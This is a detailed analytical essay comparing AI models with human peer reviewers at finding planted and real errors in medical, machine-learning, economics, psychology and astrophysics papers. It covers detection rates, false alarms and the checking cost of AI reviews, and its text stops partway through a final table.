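"Better" is also ambiguous. It could mean that an editor who asks a model for a review will learn of more errors than one who asks a volunteer, or that models are better at finding errors than scientists who are trying their hardest to find them all. Most objections to the comparison barely weaken the claim about editors, because busy volunteers are the reviewers editors get, but they leave the size of the gap in ability very uncertain.

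### Where the 27% comes from

Schroter and colleagues' reported averages for major errors work out at 29%, 30% and 33% for the three papers, rather than 27%. Neither news report explains the difference, but the minor errors almost certainly account for it.

Across the three papers, the average reviewer found 8.29 of the 27 major errors. Houghton's averages for the minor errors run from 0.85 to 1.09 of the five in each paper. The lowest and highest of the three averages are therefore known and the third lies between them, so the total is between 2.79 and 3.03 of 15. Adding the two classes gives a detection rate between

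$$\frac{8.29 + 2.79}{42} \approx 26.4\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{8.29 + 3.03}{42} \approx 27.0\%$$

The 27% figure is probably the rate for all 42 planted errors, averaged over the three papers, since the first paper alone would give 26% at most.

If so, 27% is the right human figure to compare with a model's score for all the errors. For major errors alone, the figures are 31% for the humans and at least 94% for Opus 5.5, so the gap is still at least 63 percentage points. It seems unlikely that the weakest model did worse than the average human on major errors, because it would have had to find nearly every minor one.

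The 27% also includes reviewers who had just received training, so it slightly overstates how well ordinary reviewers do. Two researchers scored the human reviews, while two AI judges scored the models' reviews. A judge that wrongly credited reviewers with one in ten of the errors they missed would have raised the human score from 27% to 34%, which would hardly change the comparison.

### Old reviewers and new papers

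*The BMJ* accepted the first article about the experiment in November 2003, so the human reviews are at least 23 years old. Reviewers may have improved since then. For example, BMJ now asks them to compare a trial manuscript with its completed reporting checklist.

The best evidence on later reviewers comes from Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*. They collected 119 reports of randomised trials published in *The BMJ* and other medical journals in 2015 and 2016, along with the manuscripts as first submitted and all the first-round reviewers' reports. Experienced researchers judged whether each manuscript fully reported eight important items, such as how the authors randomised patients and who knew which treatment a patient was getting. The journals' reviewers had raised concerns about only 20% of the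 incompletely reported items, even when all the reports on a manuscript were combined. They also noticed only 11% of the cases where the manuscript's main outcome differed from the one in the trial's registry entry or protocol.

These were real omissions in real submissions, so the 20% can't be compared directly with the *BMJ* reviewers' 27%. The sample also includes only manuscripts that the journals eventually published, and reviewers may have written more critical reports on those the journals rejected. Still, the 20% doesn't suggest that reviewers improved greatly in the decade or so after the *BMJ* experiment. Today's reviewers would need to find about twice as many errors as the *BMJ* reviewers did to match the weakest of the 15 models, and three and a half times as many to match Opus 5.5.

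The news reports mention no human reviewers for the 2026 papers in the newer half of Rust's experiment, so the human score of 27% applies only to the three old papers. If the 96% is an equal average of the two sets and Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in the newer one, the fair comparison is 93% against 27% on the *BMJ* papers. People might also have found the newer papers easier, though untrained reviewers' scores on two of the *BMJ* papers differed by only about six percentage points, less than a tenth of the gap between Opus 5.5 and the humans.

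### What each side was asked to do

The *BMJ* reviewers got the journal's standard guidance and wrote ordinary reviews. Apparently nobody told them about the planted errors, although some worked out that the papers had been altered. Neither news report includes the models' prompts. If Rust's team asked for a list of methodological errors, the models had a narrower and easier job than the humans.

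The other half of the study by Chauvin and colleagues suggests how much this could matter. They recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a trial and gave them a short online training module and a tool called COBPeer. The tool breaks each of the eight matters into specific points and requires a yes or no on whether the manuscript reports each one. The researchers were allowed 30 minutes per manuscript, although nobody timed them. They caught 86% of the incompletely reported matters, compared with 20% for the journals' own reviewers.

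That gap of 66 percentage points between two groups of people is almost as large as the 69-point gap between Opus 5.5 and the *BMJ* reviewers. The novices had an easier task than a general reviewer, because the tool listed exactly which omissions counted, and checking a paper for listed items takes less skill than judging a trial's design. They also raised more false alarms, flagging 39% of the items that the authors had reported fully, compared with 23% for the usual reviewers. But if the models' prompts resembled a checklist, much of the models' lead over the *BMJ* reviewers could come from those prompts.

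Asking human reviewers to be more thorough probably isn't enough. Cochrane found two studies, covering 421 manuscripts, in which journals emailed reviewers reminders to check the items on a reporting checklist. The reminders probably made little or no difference to how completely the papers reported those items. COBPeer may have worked because reviewers using it could not skip an item.

An editor can write whatever prompt works best and send it to a model with every manuscript, whereas few senior volunteers would agree to fill in a long form. That is a good practical reason to use a model, but it doesn't show that the model is better than a person who has the same form.

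### Effort and stopping early

The *BMJ* reviewers were unpaid, and knowing that they were in a study could have changed how hard they tried. Schroter and colleagues argued that any such effect was probably the same in all three groups of reviewers. If so, it would not change the differences between groups, which their conclusion about training depends on. But it could still bias a comparison with AI models, which were in none of the groups.

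Lack of pay probably doesn't fully explain the human reviewers' scores. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts, chosen because editors and authors considered them unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure the two Harvard researchers could construct. But they were judging the quality of article reviews, and a paid expert told to find every error in a trial might still come much closer to 96%.

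A reviewer may also choose to stop before listing every error. Richard Smith, the former editor of *The BMJ*, wrote in *Times Higher Education* that he had put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom spotted more than five. Wells and Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, each replied on the letters page. Greenhalgh had been one of the 300, apparently in the eight-error experiment that preceded the one with 14. Greenhalgh had told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered a fuller list, which the editors never requested. That review would have scored three out of eight at most.

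Greenhalgh thought that many others would have done the same, and most reviewers in the later experiment could have, since they recommended rejection. Once a reviewer has decided to recommend rejection, the remaining errors don't change the advice.

But early stopping can't account for most of the gap. The average reviewer reported fewer than four of the 14 errors in a paper, while Opus 5.5 reported more than 13. If stopping explained the whole difference, the average reviewer must have noticed more than 13 errors and left nine or ten of them out of the review. Stopping also can't explain why reviewers who did not recommend rejection scored even lower.

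Greenhalgh's more basic complaint was that *The BMJ*'s staff treated reviewing as a technical task of spotting errors rather than a matter of interpretation and judgement. For an editor deciding whether to publish, a review that identifies three fatal flaws is as useful as one that lists 14 errors, but an author who hopes to repair the paper needs the longer list. A detection rate measures only how useful a review is to the author.

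### One reviewer against a panel

BMJ's journals seek at least two outside reviewers for most articles, so an editor normally sees the combined findings of several people. If each reviewer has a 27% chance of reporting any given error, and the reviewers miss errors independently of one another, the share that three of them find between them is

$$1 - (1 - 0.27)^3 = 1 - 0.73^3 \approx 0.61$$

On these assumptions, a panel of three reviewers would find more errors than the weakest model, which found 53%. Ten reviewers would find 95.7% and eleven would find 96.9%, so it would take eleven to match Opus 5.5.

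This calculation overestimates the panel because it treats every error as equally hard to spot. In the *BMJ* papers, some errors, such as biased randomisation, were easier to spot than others. An error that is hard for one reviewer is usually hard for the next one too, so adding reviewers mostly produces more reports of the easy errors.

Suppose that half the errors are easy and half are hard, and that any one reviewer has a 50% chance of reporting each easy error and a 4% chance of reporting each hard one. The average is still 27%, but three reviewers would now find 87.5% of the easy errors and only 11.5% of the hard ones, or about half of the total.

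| Reviewers on the panel | All errors equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 47% | 41% |
| 3 | 61% | 50% |
| 11 | 97% | 68% |
| 62 | nearly 100% | 96% |

The 50% and 4% are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. If a paper has $k$ errors and each reviewer has a chance $p_i$ of finding error $i$, a panel of $n$ randomly chosen reviewers finds on average

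$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1 - p_i)^n$$

For a given average chance and a panel of two or more, this is highest when all the $p_i$ are equal, and any spread in difficulty lowers it. So 61% is the most an editor could expect from three such reviewers picked at random. An editor who picks people with different skills, such as a clinician and a statistician, might do better.

Different AI systems also miss some of the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems, which each caught between 30 and 71 of the errors. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500, but all eleven missed the same seven. Litvak had created each of those seven by deleting information from the paper.

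The closest real measurement for human panels comes from Chauvin and colleagues, who merged all the reviewers' reports on each manuscript and found that together they caught 20% of omissions. This figure covers only omissions, but it is far below what a simple calculation assuming independent reviewers would suggest.

A fair comparison would also let the AI side combine several systems. Pooling all eleven raised Litvak's total from 71 errors to 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from using different systems. Most of the systems cost less than 50 cents per paper, and an editor could add several far more easily than a third human reviewer.

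### Speed and the time needed for checking

According to Гоменюк, the models' average review times ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes. The *BMJ* reviewers took about 113 minutes, the midpoint between the averages for trained and untrained reviewers in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. By that measure, the slowest model was about 7 times as fast as a person and the fastest about 80 times. Neither news report gives each model's time alongside its score, so the fastest model may have been one of the least accurate.

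The difference in how long authors wait is even larger. The *BMJ* reviewers had three weeks to do their two hours of work, while a model can start as soon as the manuscript arrives.

A model's review also takes human time, because someone has to check which criticisms are right. How long this takes depends mainly on how many there are. In Litvak's test, the most successful model, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, averaged 51 comments per paper, of which about seven matched planted errors. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 23 comments and caught about five planted errors. At two minutes per comment, checking would take 102 minutes for GPT-5.5's list and about 45 for Claude's.

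Those were psychology papers and older models, and the two minutes is a guess. If a medical trial drew the same numbers of comments, the longer list would take 103 to 118 minutes in total, including the model's own time, which is about as long as a human review. The shorter list would take 47 to 62 minutes, reducing the model's speed advantage from between 7 and 80 times to about twice. The editor also has to weigh a human reviewer's criticisms, but probably fewer of them. Litvak considers this kind of checking the bottleneck for AI review in general.

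Even if checking uses up all the time saved, the editor may still learn of more errors. After about two hours of human work, an editor with Opus 5.5's review of a *BMJ* test paper could know of about 13 planted errors, whereas a volunteer would find about four in the same time. This assumes that whoever checks the list can tell correct criticisms from false alarms.

### An experiment that would measure the gap

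If *The BMJ* still has the original reviews, an easy first step would be to have Rust's two AI judges score them against the same answer key they used for the models. If the judges also arrived at about 27%, the difference in scoring would no longer be a worry. The models could also review the three papers again with the journal's guidance from the time as their only prompt.

Measuring the gap in ability would require new human reviewers. They would read altered trial reports from 2026 and be randomly assigned one of two sets of instructions. One group would write a normal journal review. The other would get a checklist and be paid to list every error they could find, even after deciding that the paper was hopeless. The models would get the same two sets of instructions, and the human reviewers would have to agree not to use AI. Graders would score all the reviews together without knowing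 which came from models.

If human reviewers who were paid to list every error found 60% of them, instructions and effort would explain nearly half of the gap between the reviewers' 27% and the models' 96%. If they found 35%, most of the gap would be due to the models' greater ability.

Each paper should also appear in its original form, so that the scorers can see how often reviewers report a flaw that nobody planted. The researchers should record how long people spend checking each list. Because several reviewers would read each paper, the researchers could draw panels of three from the real reviews and count the flaws each panel found in total, without assuming that reviewers find flaws independently of one another.

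The experiment would not need to be large. Scores on the first *BMJ* paper had a standard deviation of 1.9 major errors out of nine, or 21 percentage points. With that much variation, 50 reviewers per paper would be enough to estimate the human average to within about six points. Using many papers, with more than the same 14 types of error, would matter more, because three papers are weak evidence of how difficult a typical trial report is.

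## Tests with planted errors in other fields

Claude Opus 5.5's 96% detection rate comes from a test of 14 types of error in one kind of study. Other researchers have planted their own errors in papers on machine learning, economics, psychology and astrophysics, and the best detection rates in their tests range from 39% to 99%. Some of that spread is because newer models do better than older ones. Much of the rest depends on which errors the researchers planted and how they scored the answers.

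### Errors that undermine a paper's main claim

The lowest of these scores, which is also the oldest, comes from *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025). It started with 623 papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 each planted errors by listing the main claims of every paper, then rewriting passages so that the paper no longer supported one of those claims. The models were told to make realistic mistakes that a master's student who hadn't read the paper in depth would miss.

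The team then removed the easy errors. A fresh copy of the model that had written an error first judged whether it was too easy. If it wasn't, the copy searched the altered paper for it, knowing that someone had broken a claim. The team discarded the error if the copy found it. Only 39% of Gemini's valid errors and 7% of GPT-5's passed both checks. The final set has 713 papers with one planted error each.

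Five models read these papers, and each could return up to ten passages, ranked by importance. A passage counted as a find if its wording was close enough to any passage the error affected, or if an AI judge accepted it. The models did not have to explain what was wrong. Researchers checked a sample of 58 planted errors and considered 57 valid. The automatic scoring differed from their judgment in 7 of 253 cases.

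| Model | 1 guess | 3 guesses | 6 guesses | 10 guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 gained the most from extra guesses partly because it made many of them. It returned about 8.5 passages per paper, while Gemini returned fewer than four. But an editor who read everything GPT-5 flagged would have to read about 22 passages for each planted error found, compared with 11 for one who read only its first guess.

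### Newer models on machine-learning papers

All five of those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is mainly of historical interest. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on 15 machine-learning papers and 15 astrophysics papers from 2026. AI models planted 357 errors in citations, numbers, mathematics and general content. Some were subtle, such as a typo, and others blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. Each altered copy of a paper contained up to four errors, and three AI judges from different developers voted on whether a review had caught them.

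GPT-5.5 found 81% of the errors in the machine-learning papers. That is about twice GPT-5's score in FLAWS, but the difference doesn't measure progress between the models, because Zubeldia's team did not exclude errors that a model could find. Typos are also much easier to catch than broken arguments, if the reviewer thinks they are worth mentioning.

The model and prompt made a large difference. When the prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. With 978 lines of instructions, Opus rose to 53% and Gemini to 37%, while GPT-5.5 hardly changed. Two small models trained on past reviews or for error detection found less than 3% of the errors in either field. If Rust's medical experiment used detailed prompts, some of the 15 models could do much worse for an editor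 who simply asks for a review.

### Subtle errors written by experts

AI models may plant the kinds of error that other AI models easily recognise. *SciReview*, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) from ICML 2026, avoids this by having human experts write the errors. Each task starts with a research text by an expert. A specialist then adds a few plausible errors with serious consequences and explains why each is wrong.

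The rules exclude wrong facts that a reader could look up, unsupported assertions, and changed definitions that leave the text self-consistent. To find the remaining errors, a reader has to work through the argument. The researchers used three leading models to grade the errors by difficulty, and *SciReview* describes each task as containing errors at different levels of agreement among those models. The set is therefore harder than an unfiltered one, but it still includes errors that at least one model found.

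GPT-5.4 had the highest average detection rate, 62%. No model found all the errors in more than one text. The researchers also applied a stricter rule that disqualified a whole run for a single false alarm. GPT-5.4's score then fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%.

If GPT-5.4 found about the same share of errors in every run, at most about one run in six had no false alarms. Gemini's original score was at most 62%, so it kept at least 73% of that score. Human experts also rated Gemini's reviews highest for overall quality.

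The researchers suggest that a model with a high detection rate may be relying on surface patterns instead of careful reasoning. They may be right, but a model that reasons well would show the same drop if it reported every faint suspicion. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI checks on code and scientific results, readers can learn little about one setting from a detection rate measured in another unless they also know the false-alarm rate and scoring rule behind it.

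The strict rule is also harsher than most editors would be, since an editor would gladly dismiss one mistaken criticism to learn of three real errors. But GPT-5.4's tendency to raise false alarms could be a serious drawback for an editor with a hundred manuscripts and little time.

### Errors in policy evaluations

The highest score comes from economics. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), at the University of Zurich, wanted to check 1,000 AI-written papers on the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies, but paying people to check them all would have cost too much. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, they therefore drew up a list of error types, the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED), and built a benchmark to measure how reliably AI systems find such errors.

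The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about 83%, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. This rise took 18 months. Because the scores all come from the same benchmark, they are much better evidence of progress than a comparison between FLAWS and a later test.

The 99% applies to papers with one error each. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also tested 18 combinations of models and settings on papers with two errors. Detection got worse, perhaps because a model that has found one serious problem searches less thoroughly for the next. The two-error test did not include every recent model, and Opus 5.5's 96% on papers with 14 errors suggests that the problem is now small, at least for familiar errors in medical trials.

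Even a very high detection rate doesn't guarantee a complete list when a paper has many errors. If a model has a 99% chance of finding each of 14 errors, and its misses are independent, it finds all of them in

$$0.99^{14} \approx 0.87$$

or 87% of papers. At 96% per error, it finds all 14 in only 56% of papers. An author who corrected everything on the model's list would quite often still have a flawed paper.

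To measure precision, an expert judged whether the errors that a model reported were real. The model was Codex 5.5, which had the highest detection rate when the researchers chose it. Its precision may not apply to Codex 5.6 Sol, so there is no false-alarm figure to go with the 99%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found the models' own statements of confidence too unreliable to show when a person could skip the check.

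The two researchers ran an AI checker on all 1,000 papers, and it reported at least one severe error in 842 of them, according to an *Economist* article quoted in Cowen's *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (2026). The number of papers with severe errors could be lower if many of those reports were false alarms.

The lowest price at which a system could find half of CRED's errors also fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest price for finding a fifth of them fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Combinations made up largely of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were especially good value.

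In Litvak's psychology test, a higher price did not mean a higher detection rate. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 planted errors at about $0.04 each, while Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing service, caught 57 at about $8.77 each. Refine.ink did catch more of the errors that the best model missed than any other system, so it could still be worth paying for when a mistake would have serious consequences.

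### Why the scores differ

The table collects the best results. SKEPTHICAL, Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, combines several models with tools for checking calculations and reading cited papers.

| Test | Field | Best system | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT-5 | 39% with ten guesses |
| *SciReview* | Science, engineering and mathematics | GPT-5.4 | 62% |
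| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | SKEPTHICAL | 71% |
| Litvak | Psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81% |
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | Policy evaluation | Codex 5.6 Sol | 99% |

Newer models generally score higher, but model age doesn't explain all the differences in scores. In February 2026 the best models found 83% of CRED's errors. GPT-5.4, which Litvak tested in March, found 62% of the errors in SciReview and at most 60% in the psychology papers. In a 2026 University of Chicago study cited by Litvak, the best setup found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight fields.

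The removal of easy errors can change a score enormously. GPT-5 found 30.9% of the FLAWS errors that it had written itself, but those were the 7% that had survived its own filter. If we count all the discarded errors as found, GPT-5's detection rate becomes

$$0.93 + 0.07 \times 0.309 \approx 0.95$$

or about 95%. This is an upper limit, because GPT-5 discarded some errors on its opinion that they were easy, without having to find them. It also knew that the papers contained an error when it filtered them. Still, the same model with the same errors could score anywhere from 31% to nearly 95%, depending on how many easy ones the researchers kept.

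The filter affected other models' scores too. DeepSeek, which wrote none of the errors, found 39% of those that survived Gemini's filter and 28% of those that survived GPT-5's. GPT-5 may have written harder errors or been better at removing easy ones.

Litvak went through a similar process by hand. The models found the first set of planted errors too easily for the test to separate good systems from bad ones, so Litvak made it harder, partly by deleting important information from the papers. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it deliberately lowers their scores, so a score of 71% doesn't mean that the model would miss 29% of the errors in an ordinary paper.

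Researchers planted the errors in the *BMJ* papers two decades ago, and nobody has since removed the ones an AI model could find, so Opus 5.5's 96% detection rate includes any easy errors among them. To predict a model's detection rate in ordinary papers, researchers would need to know how common each type of error is in them, and Litvak points out that nobody knows this.

### Broken rules and knowledge of the subject

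A reviewer can catch some errors without knowing the subject, because they break a rule that applies to almost any study. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott give the example of a policy paper that reports an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02, which means that chance alone would produce an effect this large about one time in 50. If the paper also gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) of 10 points, the effect is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, and the p-value should be about 0.13.

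SciReview's rules call for errors that require more reasoning. In an invented example, a text correctly states that a drug's half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of it, is proportional to the volume through which the drug spreads divided by the rate at which the body clears it. The text then says that kidney failure doubles the volume and halves the clearance rate, so the half-life stays the same. Both changes lengthen the half-life, and together they quadruple it. No general checklist covers this mistake, but a reader who works through the text can find it.

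FLAWS contains errors that are harder to find without knowing the subject. One of its papers is about reviewers who cheat at computer science conferences. Reviewers bid for the papers they want, and software assigns papers partly by those bids and partly by how closely a paper matches the reviewer's own work. The cheats bid for each other's papers. In the original, the software's score for a reviewer and a paper is

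$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,T \times 2^{b}$$

where $T$ is the match between their texts, from 0 to 1, and $b$ is 1 if the reviewer bid for the paper and 0 otherwise. A bid therefore doubles the score. Gemini changed the formula to

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,T + 0.1\,b$$

In one of the paper's datasets, the average match is 0.52. Under the original formula, a bid raises the score of an average paper from 0.26 to 0.52, which is higher than any paper can score without a bid. Under the altered formula, the same bid raises the score only to 0.36, and any paper with a match above 0.72 scores higher than that without a bid. Cheating would be much less effective, so the method no longer supports the paper's claim that cheats got up to 30% of the papers they wanted.

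The altered formula doesn't look wrong by itself. A reviewer has to know how the assignment works and what a typical match is to see that 0.1 is too small. Gemini had planted the error, but when it later searched for it, it returned four passages and missed the error. Grok 4 quoted the sentence with the altered formula as its sixth guess. The AI judge rejected that guess, but the quoted wording was close enough to count as a find, so Grok got credit whether or not it had understood the problem.

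In Zubeldia and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 with the long instructions found about 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 18% of the citation errors. Contradictory numbers are visible in the paper itself, but a false description of an earlier study can look reasonable to someone who hasn't read that study. SKEPTHICAL, which looks up the cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors. In the machine-learning papers, several systems found nearly 60% of the citation errors, apparently because the models knew that literature better.

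Most of the errors planted in the medical test papers seem to be broken rules. The headline of Гоменюк's report describes them as methodological, and the best-known example is biased randomisation. Even the few that may require more knowledge, such as a weak case for doing the trial, are in papers that any medical reviewer could follow, so a high score is weak evidence that a reviewer would catch errors only a specialist would notice. For example, a trial could follow every rule of randomisation and still make a new drug look good by giving the comparison group too little of the old one, and a reviewer would have to know the usual dose to notice.

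## Searches for real errors and the problem of false alarms

Unlike a paper in which researchers have planted errors, an ordinary published paper has no list of known errors to check against, so an error that a model reports there may be real, trivial or imaginary, and someone has to find out which. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reported in August that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were proving adept at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases. Other searches have produced large totals, including 872 "major errors" in astrophysics. The reliability of such a total depends mostly on who checked the reported errors, and in some cases the only checker was another AI model.

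### Errors that authors have admitted

Papers withdrawn by their own authors come closest to having an answer key for real errors. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy used 245 papers withdrawn from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, and took each author's explanation of what was wrong as the key. They left out errors that a reader could not detect from the manuscript, such as a bug in the code. About four in five of the papers were in mathematics or physics.

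Five models from the first half of 2025 could each list up to five problems per paper. OpenAI's o3 identified the admitted error in 48% of the papers, at about six cents per paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified it in only 11%, largely because it reported no problems in 65%.

Today's models would surely find more of the admitted errors, so the other problems on the lists are now more interesting than the hit rates. Every paper had an error serious enough for its author to withdraw it, yet two AI judges accepted only 30% of o3's reported problems as real, and 35% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These precision figures are also uncertain, because the judges were o3 and a slightly later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they were partly marking their own work. A reported problem counted only if both judges accepted it, and they often disagreed. o3 had named the admitted error in 80% of the papers according to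 the Gemini judge, but in 50% according to the o3 judge. In one case, a model had reported a problem with an unnumbered equation, while the author had admitted an error in equation 13. The Gemini judge rated it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a 2025 test from the AI research group EleutherAI, has a better answer key. It lists 91 errors from 83 published papers, and each error led to a correction or retraction. The papers' authors and human annotators helped confirm the errors. Every model tested scored below 22%.

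The economist Alexis Akira Toda ran a smaller test on four published papers in economic theory, each containing an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?*, Toda asked Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and the reviewing service Refine to check them. ChatGPT Pro did best and occasionally constructed a counterexample or a corrected proof, but no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. Four papers are too few to estimate a detection rate. The models may also have seen the corrections in training, but that should have made the errors easier to find, so it can't explain the failures. Toda still thinks that a competent person working with a leading model can outperform current peer review.

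Castillo-Ramirez (2026), a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, describes a more successful check in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* He asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check a 2023 article he had co-written, which contained a calculation he had long doubted. The model reported a mistake in the proof of Theorem 17, and that the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had pointed out the same mistake a few months earlier, which confirmed the model's finding.

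### Searches without an answer key

Scalene (2025), a newsletter about AI and peer review, summarises a study in which researchers built a "Correctness Checker" on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, and reported an average of 4.66 per paper. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%.

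The checker also missed a good deal, since it caught only 60% of the errors that the researchers planted as a test. If its precision and detection rate were the same for all the published papers, the average paper would contain

$$\frac{4.66 \times 0.83}{0.60} \approx 6.4$$

objective mistakes. Most of those it reported were minor. A Chinese news report, 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, adds that the checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, which makes a bare flag useless for choosing which papers to investigate. About 31% of the papers from NeurIPS and 24% of those from ICLR, two leading AI conferences, had at least one reported mistake that might affect how readers interpret the results. That is a more useful list, but the 83% may not apply to it. Deciding whether a mistake affects the results takes more judgement than deciding whether a formula is wrong.

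Castillo-Ramirez also had AI check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of research. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed that all five were real. This is encouraging but weak evidence of very high precision, because a checker with 80% precision would still get all five right about a third of the time. He doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

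Some agents try to repeat the work in a paper, which lets them find errors that can't be found by reading the manuscript alone. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent that tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics. It raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them. 程 reports that a company had an agent audit the 168 papers chosen for talks at the 2026 ICML conference. Of these, 92 made at least five claims that the agent could test. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of those 92, and more than 80% in only eight.

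One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The agent found that the figure was 6.31% in the version the authors released, about eight times as much, which no reviewer could have learned from the text. But a claim that an agent can't reproduce isn't necessarily false. Some code lacked important files or depended on incompatible software, and four papers relied on AI models that had since gone offline. The agent may also have failed at a task that a person could do.

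No one seems to have done a comparable search in medicine yet, in which an AI checker reads hundreds of published trials and experts check what it reports. The precision figures from AI research and mathematics may not carry over to trials, because many criticisms of a trial concern how much a weakness is likely to have distorted the result, and experts can disagree about that more than about whether a formula is wrong.

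### The 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

In November 2026 Casey Handmer, a physicist and entrepreneur, announced on X a search for errors in the astrophysics literature. The project used Claude Opus 5.5, the model that scored highest in Rust's experiment, and listed 872 "major errors" on its website. Handmer said that the project had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000, and that most of the errors remained uncorrected.

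*In defense of astrophysics* (2026), by Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, examines how the project arrived at its total. Durrett found that the project had given the 50,000 papers only a shallow screen for things like retractions, text shared with other papers, leftover chatbot phrases and forgotten "TODO" notes, and that this turned up very little. The detailed check covered the 200 most-cited papers and another 459 that the project added later.

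The 872 reported errors came from 659 papers, not 50,000, so the rate is 1.3 per paper rather than fewer than two per hundred. Either much of the best-known work in astrophysics contains a major error or many of the reports are wrong.

Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, examined a few of the entries about papers he knew. The first was about a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues, which compares simulated galaxies with real ones to explain why heavier galaxies contain a larger share of elements heavier than helium. Astronomers can't sample a distant galaxy's gas, so they estimate its composition from its light, using a conversion formula called a calibration. Different calibrations give different answers. Claude objected that the simulations matched the observations only because the paper had mixed calibrations for galaxies from different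 periods.

Torrey thought the statement that the simulations matched the observations was perhaps generous, but that it was supported by evidence and was not an error. The project's "correct" replacement was not a full sentence and was barely readable. It also relied too heavily on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid doing because they know individual calibrations are uncertain. Torrey doesn't seem to have been defending a favourite result, since he co-wrote one of the papers that the project itself apparently lists as critical of the original claim.

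Torrey also examined the fourth entry, about a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues on how to simulate exploding stars. According to the entry, one step of the method breaks the exact conservation of momentum that the authors claim. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an explosion pushes two clouds of gas in opposite directions, with pushes of +10 and −10, which add up to zero. If the program then doubles the first push and triples the second, they become +20 and −30, and the total is −10. The arithmetic is easy to check, but it takes someone who knows the method to judge whether the authors meant their claim to cover the enlarged pushes, and whether the imbalance would matter in a simulated galaxy.

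Durrett concludes that many of the 872 entries are the AI's errors, not the astronomers', and that experts could spot them quickly. Torrey's checks are good evidence of false alarms near the top of the list, but they can't show how common these are, because he chose a few papers he happened to know. The project does not appear to have replied publicly. It could estimate the share of entries that are real errors to within about ten percentage points by drawing 100 at random and sending each to a specialist who had no part in the paper.

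### Why most flags can be wrong

A checker with a high detection rate can still be wrong about most of the papers it flags. This happens when serious errors are rare, because sound papers then far outnumber flawed ones and the checker flags some of them by mistake.

Take a hypothetical set of 1,000 published trials, of which 50 have a serious error. A checker flags 96% of the flawed trials, which is 48. It also wrongly flags 20% of the 950 sound ones, which is 190. Of the 238 flagged papers, 48 are flawed, so about one flag in five is right. In general, if $p$ is the share of papers with a serious error, $d$ the share of those that the checker flags, and $f$ the share of sound papers that it wrongly flags, then

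$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1 - p)\,f}$$

The next table uses the same 1,000 trials and 48 correct flags, and changes only the false-alarm rate $f$. The last column is based on an assumed two hours of expert time to check each flagged paper.

| Sound papers wrongly flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right | Hours of checking per serious error found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
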